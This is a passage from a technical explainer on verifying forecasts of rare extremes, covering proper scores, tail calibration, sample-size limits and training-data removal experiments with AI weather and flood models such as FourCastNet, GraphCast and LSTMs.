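The number of ensemble members causes a different problem. Even a perfect 50-member ensemble can only give probabilities in steps of 2%, so it often gives a rare event 0%. If the true chance is 1% every day, it will give 0% on about 61% of days, 2% on 31%, and 4% or more on 9%. The event happens on 1% of the days in each group, so the zeros are too low and the other forecasts are too high. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) reports the same pattern when small ensembles forecast a more common event.

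An ensemble can also miss events because its members are too alike. Wessel and colleagues found that 39–45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than any forecast in ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, a 64-member AI ensemble from Google. Fourteen extra members can't explain a gap that large. The physics-based forecasts were too similar, especially at short lead times.

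### Underprediction that selection creates

Even a perfect forecast of the average will look too low if we check it only on the days that turned out extreme. Suppose an outcome follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the forecast explains 0.8 of that variance. The remaining 0.2 comes from chance, which no forecaster could predict. The forecast is unbiased because its errors average zero over all days.

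If we keep only the days when the outcome was above 2, the forecasts for those days were high on average, but chance also tended to push the outcomes up. For a bell curve, on average 0.8y of an outcome y was predictable and 0.2y was chance. Outcomes above 2 average 2.37, so the forecast is too low by an average of 0.2 × 2.37, or 0.47. Outcomes above 3 average 3.28, and the shortfall is 0.66. The errors grow with the severity of the event even though nothing is wrong with the forecast. If we instead choose the days when the *forecast* was above 2, its average error is zero.

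Van Velthoven and colleagues prove, without assuming a bell curve, that raising the threshold for any given forecast situation either increases the average shortfall or leaves it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues (2026), not the group that studied the Pacific Northwest heatwave, found that AI models underpredicted records by more as the margin grew. Because of the selection effect, this alone can't prove that the models fail to extrapolate. Real curves combine many forecast situations, so their exact shape is harder to interpret.

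Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* that a model's underprediction grows linearly beyond the largest value in its training data, but their test has the same problem. Their proof is a sketch that assumes the model responds too weakly at the edge of its data. To test the claim, they plotted the errors of ten AI models during four extreme events, at places where the temperature was more than two standard deviations from normal. Five days ahead, the shortfall grew by up to 0.28 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of heat, and by 0.34 to 0.56 for cold. But in the example above, a perfect forecast has a slope of 0.2, and one that explained 72% of the variance would have a slope of 0.28. Many temperatures two standard deviations from normal are also within the range of the training data. The slopes may reflect a limit on extrapolation,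 but they could also reflect how predictable each event was.

Selection doesn't explain every shortfall. A single run of a perfect physics-based model with the same information would also be 0.47 too low on average for outcomes above 2, because its random departures from the mean are unrelated to the real ones. So if one system falls further short than another on the same events, the difference must have another cause, such as less information or a bias. However, the perfect run predicts values above 3 as often as they occur, while the conditional mean does so only about 30% as often. Counting predicted extremes over all days can therefore reveal smoothing without the effects of selection.

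### Which errors more data would fix

| Cause | Usual error on extremes | Would more extreme examples help? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cases have little weight | Too weak | Yes | Larger network, longer training |
| Squared-error training | Too weak and too few | Very little | Different loss, or an ensemble |
| No data for the conditions | Either direction | Yes | Physical equations, or an assumed tail |
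| Coarse grid | Peaks too weak | Only if they are more detailed | Finer grid, or a model that adds local detail |
| Few ensemble members | Some probabilities too low, others too high | No | More members, or a fitted curve |

Several of these causes usually act together, so when a model underestimates a storm's strength, the forecast alone doesn't show which cause is responsible. The clearest evidence comes from changing one part of a system at a time, as Subich and colleagues did with the loss function. Their result shows that GraphCast's storms were weaker than its training data justified, but not how the model would handle a storm stronger than any in those data.

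### When a model overstates the tail

Weighting rare events more heavily in training can make a model overestimate their probability. If a developer gives storms ten times the weight of other cases, the model will forecast a 34% chance of a storm when the true probability is 5%, unless the developer corrects for the weights afterwards. Training only on cases that turned out extreme would be worse, because the model would score best by predicting an extreme every time.

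Small errors in a forecast distribution can also have large effects on its tail. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve and the record is three standard deviations above the mean. A forecast distribution centred just 0.2 standard deviations too high makes breaking the record look 1.9 times as likely as it is. One that is 10% too wide makes it look 2.4 times as likely, and one that is 10% too narrow makes it look only a third as likely. Errors this small barely affect an average score.

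A fitted curve can overstate extremes if it has the wrong shape. Wessel and colleagues adjusted ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by fitting bell curves to its temperature forecasts, a common way to correct bias and a spread that is too narrow. The raw ensemble forecast about 0.7 times as many heat records as occurred, while the adjusted one forecast about 1.4 times as many. Generative models that start from bell-curve noise may instead understate extremes, and Garg and colleagues point out that this includes diffusion models.

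AI ensembles have both overstated and understated extremes. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted the 2022 heat values that beat the old record by more than two standard deviations of the yearly maximum. Two days ahead, two of the AI ensembles forecast 2.2 and 2.5 times as many as occurred, while the other two forecast about two-thirds as many. The physics-based ensemble forecast 8.3 times as many, perhaps partly because its climate differs from that of ERA5, which defined the records. These ratios rest on only 28 cases, some probably from the same heatwaves. Ten days ahead, two AI ensembles forecast 5.3 and 6.9 times too many wind values that beat the old record by the same margin, based on 200 cases.

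## How forecasts of rare events are scored, and how many events a test needs

People tend to judge forecasts after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people in 2009. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press attributed superior skill to the economists who had predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses these cases to show that when people judge forecasts only on disasters, the best strategy is to predict disaster all the time.

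### The forecaster's dilemma

Take the riverside town again, with its 10 floods in 1,000 days, and add a fourth forecaster, Dan, who gives a 100% chance of flooding every morning. The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better.

| Forecaster | Chance of flooding given | Brier score, all days | Brier score, flood days only |
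|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1% every day | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
| Ben | 40% on 20 days, 0.2% on the rest | 0.0068 | 0.49 |
| Carla | 4% on the same 20 days, 0.94% on the rest | 0.0094 | 0.93 |
| Dan | 100% every day | 0.99 | 0 |

Dan's record is perfect if we count only the flood days. But a town that followed his advice would buy sandbags every day and spend $5,000,000, five times what it would lose by following Anna's.

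Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation where only a third of the variance in the outcome was predictable. An honest forecaster reported the predictable part, while an "extremist" always added 2.5 standard deviations to it. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the honest forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12. When nearly all of the variance was predictable, the honest forecaster did better on the extremes too. The dilemma is therefore worst where forecasts are most uncertain. It arises from the selection effect described in the previous section, which makes an honest forecast look too low on extreme days.

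Giving extreme days more weight, without dropping the others, still rewards forecasters for overstating the risk. A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability. The Brier score, where lower is better, is proper. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, its expected value is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and the forecaster can change only the first term, which is lowest when p = q. If the score is multiplied by 10 on flood days, the expected value becomes 10q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = 10q/(1 + 9q). If the true chance is 5%, the best report is 34%, the same overstatement that tenfold weights produce in training. If days without floods get zero weight, the best report is 100% whenever a flood is possible.

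When a proper score for a full distribution is multiplied by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, the forecast with the best expected score is proportional to w(y)g(y), where g is the true density. If floods count ten times, for example, the score rewards forecasts that would be right if floods were ten times as common relative to other outcomes.

Choosing test cases by what the systems forecast also lets developers manipulate a comparison between two systems. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines an agency comparing systems A and B on hours with at least 20 mm of rain, where B's developers see A's forecast first. If the agency tests only the hours in which either system forecast at least 20 mm, B's developers can raise a lower forecast to exactly 20 mm to add an hour on which they expect to beat A. If it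 tests only the hours in which A forecast at least 20 mm, A's developers can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. Grouping one system's cases by its forecasts is still a sound way to check its calibration, unless its developers have a reason to move forecasts across the boundary.

### Scores that look only at the tail

A safer approach keeps every day in the test but scores only the part of each forecast that concerns extremes. For a forecast of a quantity such as temperature, a common proper score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

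CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, y is the observed value, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS therefore adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the thresholds above a level t:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Suppose a city has a 10% chance of reaching 43 °C tomorrow and will otherwise stay below 40 °C. With t set to 40 °C, a forecaster who gives these odds scores 0.03 if the day is mild and 2.43 if it is hot, for an expected score of 0.27. Someone who rules out anything above 40 °C scores 0 on a mild day and 3 on a hot one, for an expected score of 0.30. Someone who always predicts 43 °C scores 3 on every mild day and has an expected score of 2.7. False alarms now count against the forecaster, so always predicting disaster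 is no longer a good strategy.

In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the honest forecaster again ranked first under this score, with 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist. But a forecaster who knew nothing about the day and always gave the long-run distribution scored 0.019, so the score barely separated informed from uninformed forecasts.

The threshold can differ between places and seasons as long as it doesn't depend on the outcomes being tested. Wessel and colleagues set theirs using 1979–2017 weather, separately for each grid cell, month and time of day. A model that gives only one value needs an extra step before this score can be used. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* fits a conversion to probabilities on the test data itself, while *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) treats the forecasts at neighbouring grid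 points as members of an ensemble.

Taggart instead splits the squared error into a part for values below the threshold and a part for values above it. Each part still gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true average. But the upper part penalizes false alarms more than misses. If the forecast is 2 degrees above the threshold and the outcome is 2 degrees below, the penalty is 12, while the penalty for the reverse is 4. Biegert and colleagues point out that this may not suit a user for whom a missed hazard is worse than a false alarm.

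### The occurrence ratio and tail calibration

Scores rank forecasters but don't show whether a forecaster predicts too many extremes or too few. The occurrence ratio shows this by dividing the number of extremes forecast by the number observed. For a probabilistic forecast, the number forecast is the sum of the stated probabilities. A ratio below 1 means the forecasts contained too few extremes. Some researchers, including Wessel and colleagues, publish the inverse, so in their papers a ratio above 1 means too few.

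Errors can cancel out in this ratio. Carla's is almost exactly 1, although her probabilities for the dangerous days are ten times too low. In tests by Biegert and colleagues on 2022 weather, ECMWF's physics-based model forecast 0.99 times as many wind records as occurred. Yet 62% of the records it forecast didn't occur, and it missed 62% of the records that did occur.

The size of the exceedances needs its own check. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, work out for each exceedance of a threshold t how far up the forecast's own tail the observed value y fell:

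z = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

A z near 0 means the value barely passed the threshold, and a z near 1 means it was close to the most extreme value the forecast allowed. If the forecast sizes are right, the z values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 1, the forecast tail is too light. A forecaster is tail calibrated if the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the z values become evenly spread as the threshold rises towards the highest possible value.

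Neither condition implies the other. A forecaster who triples the correct probability of exceeding every level above the threshold predicts the right sizes but three times too many events. Allen and colleagues also construct a forecaster whose days of high uncertainty are unrelated to the days that are actually volatile. It predicts the right total number of extremes, but as the threshold rises, almost every extreme that occurs is far larger than that day's forecast allowed for.

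A forecaster can also pass an ordinary calibration check and still forecast extremes badly. Suppose a river's yearly peak is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 5 metres. Each year a forecaster tosses a coin. On heads, the forecast is that the peak is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 5 metres, and on tails, anywhere between 4 and 6. The middle half of the forecast, 3.5 to 4.5 metres or 4.5 to 5.5, contains the peak half the time, and the middle 90% contains it 90% of the time. The forecaster is therefore calibrated by the usual test of whether stated ranges are reliable.

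The peak passes 4.9 metres in 10% of years. The forecaster gives this a probability of 5% or 55%, depending on the coin, so the average forecast is 30% and the occurrence ratio is 3. For levels above 5 metres, which never occur, the average forecast is 25%. A stricter check would group the years by forecast and show that both forecasts are wrong. Allen and colleagues prove that a forecaster who passes this check is also tail calibrated. The check is hard to carry out in practice because real forecasters seldom issue the same distribution twice.

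Choosing between real rainfall forecasts by their average score can favor a version that is unreliable for heavy rain. Allen and colleagues took 81,548 one-day forecasts for 112 European weather stations in 2017 and 2018 and corrected ECMWF's ensemble in two ways, fitting either a logistic curve or the GEV curve from extreme value theory. The logistic version had a better average CRPS, by about 1%, but its tail was much too light at 10 and 15 mm, while the GEV version was close to tail calibrated. Even the GEV version failed some of the formal tests, including one of the sizes it forecast at the 10 mm threshold, although those tests treated all the forecasts as independent.

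Like ordinary calibration, tail calibration doesn't make a forecast useful, and Anna would pass a test of it. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) describes a way to correct forecasts that fail. It adjusts the probability of exceeding the threshold separately from the predicted sizes of events above it.

### A limit on what any score can detect

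Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no proper score can reliably separate a forecast with the right tail from one with the wrong tail. The proof is short. Take the true distribution G and mix in a small share λ of a distribution F with a heavier tail. For any proper score, the mixture's expected score is worse than the truth's by at most

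C × λ/(1 − λ)

where C is how much worse it would be to forecast G if F were true. By making λ small enough, we can bring this as close to zero as we like. But however small λ is, the far end of the mixture's tail is as heavy as F's.

Suppose rain on wet days follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 mm. A rival forecast is the same except that it gives 0.1% of its weight to a Pareto distribution with a shape of 0.5 and a scale of 5 mm. The true forecast has an expected CRPS of 2.5 mm, and the rival's is worse by 0.0000003 mm. Their probabilities of more than 20 mm of rain differ by about 0.5%. For more than 100 mm, the rival's probability is 4,000 times the true one, or one wet day in 121,000 rather than one in 485 million.

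The theorem concerns properties at the limit of the tail, such as the shape parameter and the highest possible value. Allen and colleagues extended it by showing that using several scores together doesn't help. The theorem shows that the right forecast's advantage under a proper score can be too small to notice, not that the wrong forecast scores better. Forecasts can still be scored on the probability of passing a given level, or on a level such as the one exceeded 1% of the time. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users usually want these and need the shape parameter only to estimate them. For most practical purposes, then, the shortage of data is a greater obstacle than the theorem, since telling the two rain forecasts apart at 100 mm would take 485 million wet days, more than anyone has.

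Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, partly get round the theorem for heavy-tailed data. They divide the largest observations by a high threshold taken from the data, and score only these ratios against the Pareto curve that each forecast implies. The threshold rises as the sample grows, which ties the score to the shape parameter, whereas a threshold fixed in advance would keep testing the same part of the distribution. They used the method to rank five models of injury claims from car accidents. When they divided the policyholders in one particular way, the ranking differed between groups, so the best tail model for all claims was not the best for every group. The theory assumes independent observations from one distribution, and weather in a warming climate does not meet that assumption.

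### Small probabilities cost little

Scores are also weak at telling a good small probability from a bad one. Forecasting a probability of p when the true chance is q adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% adds 0.000081. A forecast of 0.01% is also wrong by a factor of ten but adds only a hundredth as much. Even a forecast of exactly 0.1% has an expected score of about 0.001.

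The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by −ln p when the event happens and by −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't. It is proper too, and reacts much more strongly to probabilities that are too small:

| Stated chance (true chance 0.1%) | Added Brier score | Added logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000001 | Infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 0.000001 | 0.0003 |
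| 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |

If an event's true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 0% gets the same Brier score, on average, as a forecast of 0.2%. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives the example of an event that happens one time in ten. A forecaster who always says 0% gets a better Brier score than one who always says 25%. Jewson considers this plainly wrong and argues that meteorologists should replace the Brier score with one based on likelihood, such as the logarithmic score.

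Whether it is wrong depends on who uses the forecast. Taggart shows that scores of this kind measure the loss from acting on a forecast, averaged over users who act at different probabilities. The Brier score weights every threshold from 0 to 100% equally, so users who act at probabilities below 0.1%, often the ones who face catastrophe, make up only a thousandth of the average. Suppose a precaution costs a chemical plant $10,000 a day and would prevent a $50 million loss. The plant should take it at any probability above 0.02%. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecast of 0.01% leaves the plant unprotected, with an expected loss of $50,000 a day, while a forecast of 0.2% does no harm because the plant still takes the precaution.

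A 50-member ensemble often gives a rare event a probability of zero. If the event then happens, the average logarithmic score becomes infinite, however good the other forecasts are. The logarithmic score also still penalizes a tenfold overstatement of a rare event's probability nearly five times as much as a tenfold understatement.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares ways of estimating how often a language model produces a particular word, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its score gives each threshold t a weight of (t + ε)^(−α). A small ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and a larger α penalizes understatement more heavily. With α at 2 and no ε, the penalty for a tenfold understatement is nearly five times that for a tenfold overstatement, the reverse of the logarithmic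 score. One of the two leading methods tended to overestimate, and it scored best when understatement was penalized much more heavily. The other usually scored best when the two errors were penalized about equally. The choice of weights can therefore determine which system ranks first, and evaluators have to base it on the harm each kind of error would do.

### How many forecasts a test needs

No scoring rule can make up for a lack of events. If one forecaster always says 1% and another always says 0.1%, the difference between their scores on any day depends only on whether the event happened. Over a given test period, the final comparison therefore depends only on the number of events, whichever scoring rule the tester uses.

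Suppose none of 300 independent forecasts was followed by the event. If the true chance were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time, so the test shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Confirming a claim of 0.1% would take about 3,000 forecasts without an event.

The number of forecasts needed to show that a claim is wrong follows from a standard formula. If the claimed rate is p₀ and the true rate p₁, a test with a 5% risk of rejecting a correct claim and an 80% chance of catching a wrong one needs about

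n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

| True rate | Forecasts needed, claim of 1% | Forecasts needed, claim of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the claim | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 times the claim | 3,500 | 36,000 |
| 1.2 times the claim | 21,000 | 210,000 |
| Half the claim | 2,600 | 26,000 |

If a system gives events a 1% chance and they actually happen 2% of the time, detecting the error takes about 1,000 independent forecasts. If the forecast is 0.1% and the true rate is 0.2%, it takes about 10,000. In both cases, the tester expects 10 events if the forecasts are right and typically sees 20, so the number of forecasts needed depends on how many events are expected. At one forecast a day for one city, 10,000 forecasts take 27 years. At one forecast a year, testing the 1% claim takes about 1,000 years.

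The occurrence ratio is just as uncertain when events are few. If a perfect forecaster expects 10 events, chance alone will often produce from 4 to 17, which gives a ratio of expected to actual events between 0.6 and 2.5. A ratio of 2 based on 10 expected events is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster overstates the risk.

Concentrating the score on the tail doesn't reduce the amount of data needed, and it can increase it. Lerch and colleagues simulated data from a bell curve and compared that true distribution with a heavier-tailed rival, setting the sample size so that about five observations would fall in the tail being scored. When they moved the threshold far out, a test based on the ordinary logarithmic score detected the better forecast much more often than tests based on tail-weighted scores. This follows from a classical theorem that when one of two forecasts is the truth, the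 most powerful test adds up the logarithmic scores over all the data. A tail-weighted score discards some of that information. If the forecasts differ only in the tail, however, only observations there can distinguish them.

### Why a million grid cells are not a million tests

Collecting 10,000 independent cases can be hard even though AI weather models forecast the whole globe. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* compares models on about 20 million pairs of forecasts and outcomes for each variable and forecast length, but these come from 29,040 grid points and only 702 starting times, 12 hours apart, within a single year. One heatwave can cover hundreds of neighbouring points for a week, and if a model gets the high-pressure system behind it wrong, the forecasts for all those points fail together.

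If n forecasts come in groups of m, and the errors within a group have a correlation of r, the forecasts hold about as much information as n/[1 + (m − 1)r] independent ones. For example, 10,000 forecasts from 100 weather situations, with 100 grid cells in each, are equivalent to about 200 independent forecasts if the correlation is 0.5. If it is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 920, which is at best enough to tell 2% from 1% and far too few to tell 0.2% from 0.1%.

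Forecasts issued on successive days also overlap. A 10-day forecast issued on Monday and one issued on Tuesday share nine days of weather that had not happened when either was issued. Lerch and colleagues explain that even ideal forecasts made k days ahead can have related errors when issued up to k − 1 days apart.

The dependence between forecast errors is weaker than the dependence in the weather, because a good forecast already accounts for much of what neighbouring places share. Biegert and colleagues make this point about their confidence intervals, which treat scores as independent across time and space. They still expect that allowing for the dependence would widen the intervals, and they advise caution about which differences are significant.

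Wessel and colleagues used the moving-block bootstrap, which builds many artificial test periods by drawing runs of consecutive days from the real one, so that the days of a heatwave stay together, and then measures how much the scores vary between them. They still found that single events strongly affected the results at individual grid points. Because the method can only resample weather that occurred, a test year with one great heatwave can't show how the forecasts would have done in a year with a different one.

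## Experiments that remove or add extreme events in training

Checking a forecaster on rare events can take thousands of independent forecasts. Researchers can avoid some of the wait for new events by removing a whole class of past disasters from the training data, then testing the model on disasters of that class. The outcomes are already known, and researchers can train the same model with those events included for comparison. If nothing else changes, any difference between the two models is due to the missing data. Other experiments give extreme events more influence in training or add extreme events from a simulation.

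### Deleting the strongest cyclones

Sun and colleagues ran such an experiment with FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. They made five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015.

| Training set | What Sun and colleagues removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every moment with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics |
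| Random | Equally many moments, chosen at random from those without a strong cyclone |
| No western Pacific | Moments with such a pressure in the tropical western Pacific |
| No North Atlantic | Moments with such a pressure in the tropical North Atlantic |

The lower a cyclone's central pressure, the stronger it is. In ERA5, 988 hPa roughly marks the start of Category 3 on the five-step hurricane scale, so the second training set kept only cyclones of Categories 1 and 2. Sun and colleagues removed the whole world's weather data for any moment with a stronger cyclone, which reduced the set by 25%. They trained five copies of FourCastNet on each set, with different random starting weights, for a total of 25 models. Training each one took about a week on four specialised chips.

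The test storms were the 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Sun and colleagues call these Category 5, although ERA5 underestimates cyclone strength and the real number of Category 5 storms was higher. For each storm, they ran each copy from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

The models trained on the full and random sets followed the storms' development fairly well, though their storms were somewhat too weak. The model trained without strong cyclones did much worse. When a forecast started a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the model had some skill for the first day, but the predicted storm's strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa and its pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, the model predicted that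 it would weaken towards the strengths in the training data. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

Hurricane Lee in September 2023 shows how misleading such a forecast could be. Its winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour in one day. Almost all 255 forecasts from the full and random sets reached Category 5, about a day late. Without strong cyclones in training, all 255 forecasts showed Lee weakening at first and kept its central pressure above 980 hPa for five days, which amounts to a 0% chance of a Category 5 storm. Forecasters often treat agreement within an ensemble as a sign of confidence, but here five separately trained networks all made the same error.

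The usual scores did not show that the no-strong-cyclone version couldn't forecast a Category 5 storm. The full, random and no-strong-cyclone versions had similar accuracy for global weather, for weather across the tropics and for Category 1 and 2 cyclones. They also predicted the tracks of the strongest cyclones about equally well, because the large-scale winds that steer them are not rare. A weather service choosing between the three on global accuracy would have had no reason to reject the no-strong-cyclone version.

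The random set shows that losing a quarter of the data didn't cause the bad forecasts. It isn't a perfect control, because it kept every strong cyclone, so times with a strong cyclone made up a third of its data instead of a quarter. But that difference is far too small to explain why the forecasts showed storms weakening when they were strengthening fast.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the failure came from ignoring physics. At a given height, the wind circling a cyclone should roughly satisfy the gradient-wind balance:

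g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the speed of the circling wind, g gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. The left side is the pull towards the low pressure, and the right side is the outward push from the circling motion and the rotation. ERA5's cyclones obey this balance, but the forecasts didn't within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the model had trained on strong cyclones. The version that predicted Category 5 storms violated the balance about as badly as the one that couldn't, so adding the balance to training might not fix the problem.

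The experiment is harsher than real use in one respect, because it jumps from Category 2 storms in training to Category 5 in testing. A model trained on the full record already has Category 5 storms in its data, and a record-breaking storm would be only somewhat stronger. If that model's forecasts also stopped within about 8 hPa of the strongest storm in its data, its error would depend on how far the new storm exceeded the record. The result matters more for climate emulators, which are AI models that generate long stretches of artificial weather with little computing. Developers hope to use them to estimate return periods, but if an emulator can't produce storms stronger than those in its training data, 10,000 years of its output may contain little more information about such storms than the 37 years it trained on.

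### Learning from storms elsewhere

FourCastNet forecast strong cyclones in one ocean better when its training data included strong cyclones from another. After training without strong western Pacific cyclones, it still predicted that every tested storm there would strengthen, and the pressure in many of its predicted storms fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 test storms in that basin, it did about as well as the version trained on the full dataset. The version trained without strong Atlantic cyclones also clearly outperformed the one trained without strong cyclones from any ocean. The benefit of training on other oceans surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs implicitly contain information about location and the network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

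Removing Atlantic storms was an easier test than removing western Pacific ones. Only about 9% of the strong cyclones that Sun and colleagues removed were in the Atlantic, compared with about half in the western Pacific, so a model without Atlantic storms still had most of the examples. Both versions may have done worse than the full one because they had fewer strong storms to train on. Storms left in the training data also helped only if wind and pressure were related in a similar way. The set without strong tropical cyclones still contained plenty of winter storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help, because wind rises steeply as pressure falls in the tropics and the link is much looser at middle latitudes.

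The United Arab Emirates had its heaviest recorded rainfall on 16 April 2024, which gave researchers a real case to study. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports 259.5 mm in 24 hours at the wettest station and 144 mm at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth. Totals are lower in ERA5, the dataset used to train the AI models, because it averages over larger areas and its rainfall is less reliable. In ERA5, a 100 by 100 km area around Dubai had 60 mm in 12 hours, and the most in the training data was 33 mm.

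Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared three AI models on this storm in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), which appeared in 2026 under a new title.

| Forecast of the Dubai storm | Peak 12-hour rain (mm) |
|---|---|
| ERA5 | 60 |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | Over 50 |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | Over 40 |
| AIFS (ECMWF's model), 5 days ahead | Over 50 |
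| FuXi, 5 days ahead | About 25 |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 |

AIFS was comparably good seven to eight days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event quite accurately, so the storm was probably fairly predictable. FuXi's 5-day shortfall seems to have come mostly from smoothing, because the same network forecast 44 mm, above the local record, when predicting only one day ahead.

A model could have predicted rain heavier than Dubai had ever had by extending a pattern from weaker storms nearby (extrapolation) or by using what it learned from equally strong storms in other places (translocation). The rain came from a type of low-pressure system common at middle latitudes, which drew an unprecedented amount of moisture north. The training data included many storms of the same type between 20 and 50 degrees north with as much rain or more.

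To test which explanation was right, Sun and colleagues changed the training data and briefly retrained GraphCast. They capped the rain in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in 12 hours, close to Dubai's own past maximum, and left the Dubai data unchanged. The retrained model's forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. The model still predicted the low-pressure system correctly, and its accuracy over 72 other forecasts from 2024 hardly changed. This is good evidence that GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai depended on heavier rain elsewhere in the training data.

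Capping rain at 30 mm in GraphCast's training data gives weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate than removing the storms would, because the model still sees the storms and learns that even the wettest give no more than 30 mm. A model that had learned the right physical relationship from weaker storms could have unlearned it this way. Retraining GraphCast from scratch without the storms, as was done for FourCastNet, would have been a cleaner test, but it was too expensive.

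Sun and colleagues also measured which parts of the globe influenced a 6-hour rain forecast for Dubai. Both GraphCast and AIFS used information from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, the networks could use distant information in a forecast without having learned from distant storms. A simpler explanation for the transfer between regions is that such networks apply many of the same weights everywhere, so what they learn in one region carries over to the others.

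GraphCast underpredicted rainfall in some storms that were well within the range of its training data. For the five wettest storms of this kind in 2020–2023, which had 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, its 5-day forecasts peaked between 30 and 60 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. Any forecaster's predictions tend to look too low when the wettest outcomes are selected, so these five cases can't show how large the bias is. But GraphCast also predicted too few heavy rainfalls across the whole of April 2024, which selection can't explain.

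### Whether other models behave the same way

A removal experiment can establish a cause within one model, but extending the result to other models requires further argument. Sun and colleagues expect the failure on unseen cyclones to affect most current AI weather models, because those models also learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one without physical equations. The researchers describe this as speculation, along with any extension to other types of extreme weather.

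FourCastNet may be worse at extrapolation than some rivals. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) examined the storm that damaged California's Oroville Dam in 2017. The researchers changed the storm's starting conditions to those of a warmer climate and used a physics-based model's response as the reference. The AI models differed in how well they reproduced that response. Two networks of the FourCastNet type, including one with the same basic design as the network in the cyclone experiment, lost almost all of the response within 24 hours. This is a reason to repeat the cyclone experiment with another design before applying its 988 hPa ceiling, or any similar one, to GraphCast or AIFS.

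Newer models that forecast probabilities may also behave differently. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested models trained on all available data, and they dispute the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes. Some of the records they studied, like the rain in Dubai, were probably new only locally, so both findings could be right.

### River floods

Two experiments on river floods seem to reach opposite conclusions. Both used long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which process weather data day by day and store information about past conditions, such as how wet the ground is.

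Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, trained LSTMs on US rivers. In one experiment, they trained the networks only on years without a flood above the 5-year level, then tested them on the years with larger floods. The LSTMs remained more accurate than both a conventional model that represents a river basin as a few stores of water and the US government's physics-based National Water Model. A version of the LSTM that couldn't create or lose water did worse on extreme floods than the ordinary one.

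Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained an LSTM on 196 Swiss river basins and tested it on artificial storms of increasing intensity. However much rain fell, the network could not predict a flow above 73 mm a day (enough water to cover the whole basin to that depth). This ceiling was well below the highest flow in its training data, 183 mm a day.

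The ceiling follows from the network's design. An LSTM's prediction is a weighted sum of its memory outputs:

flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

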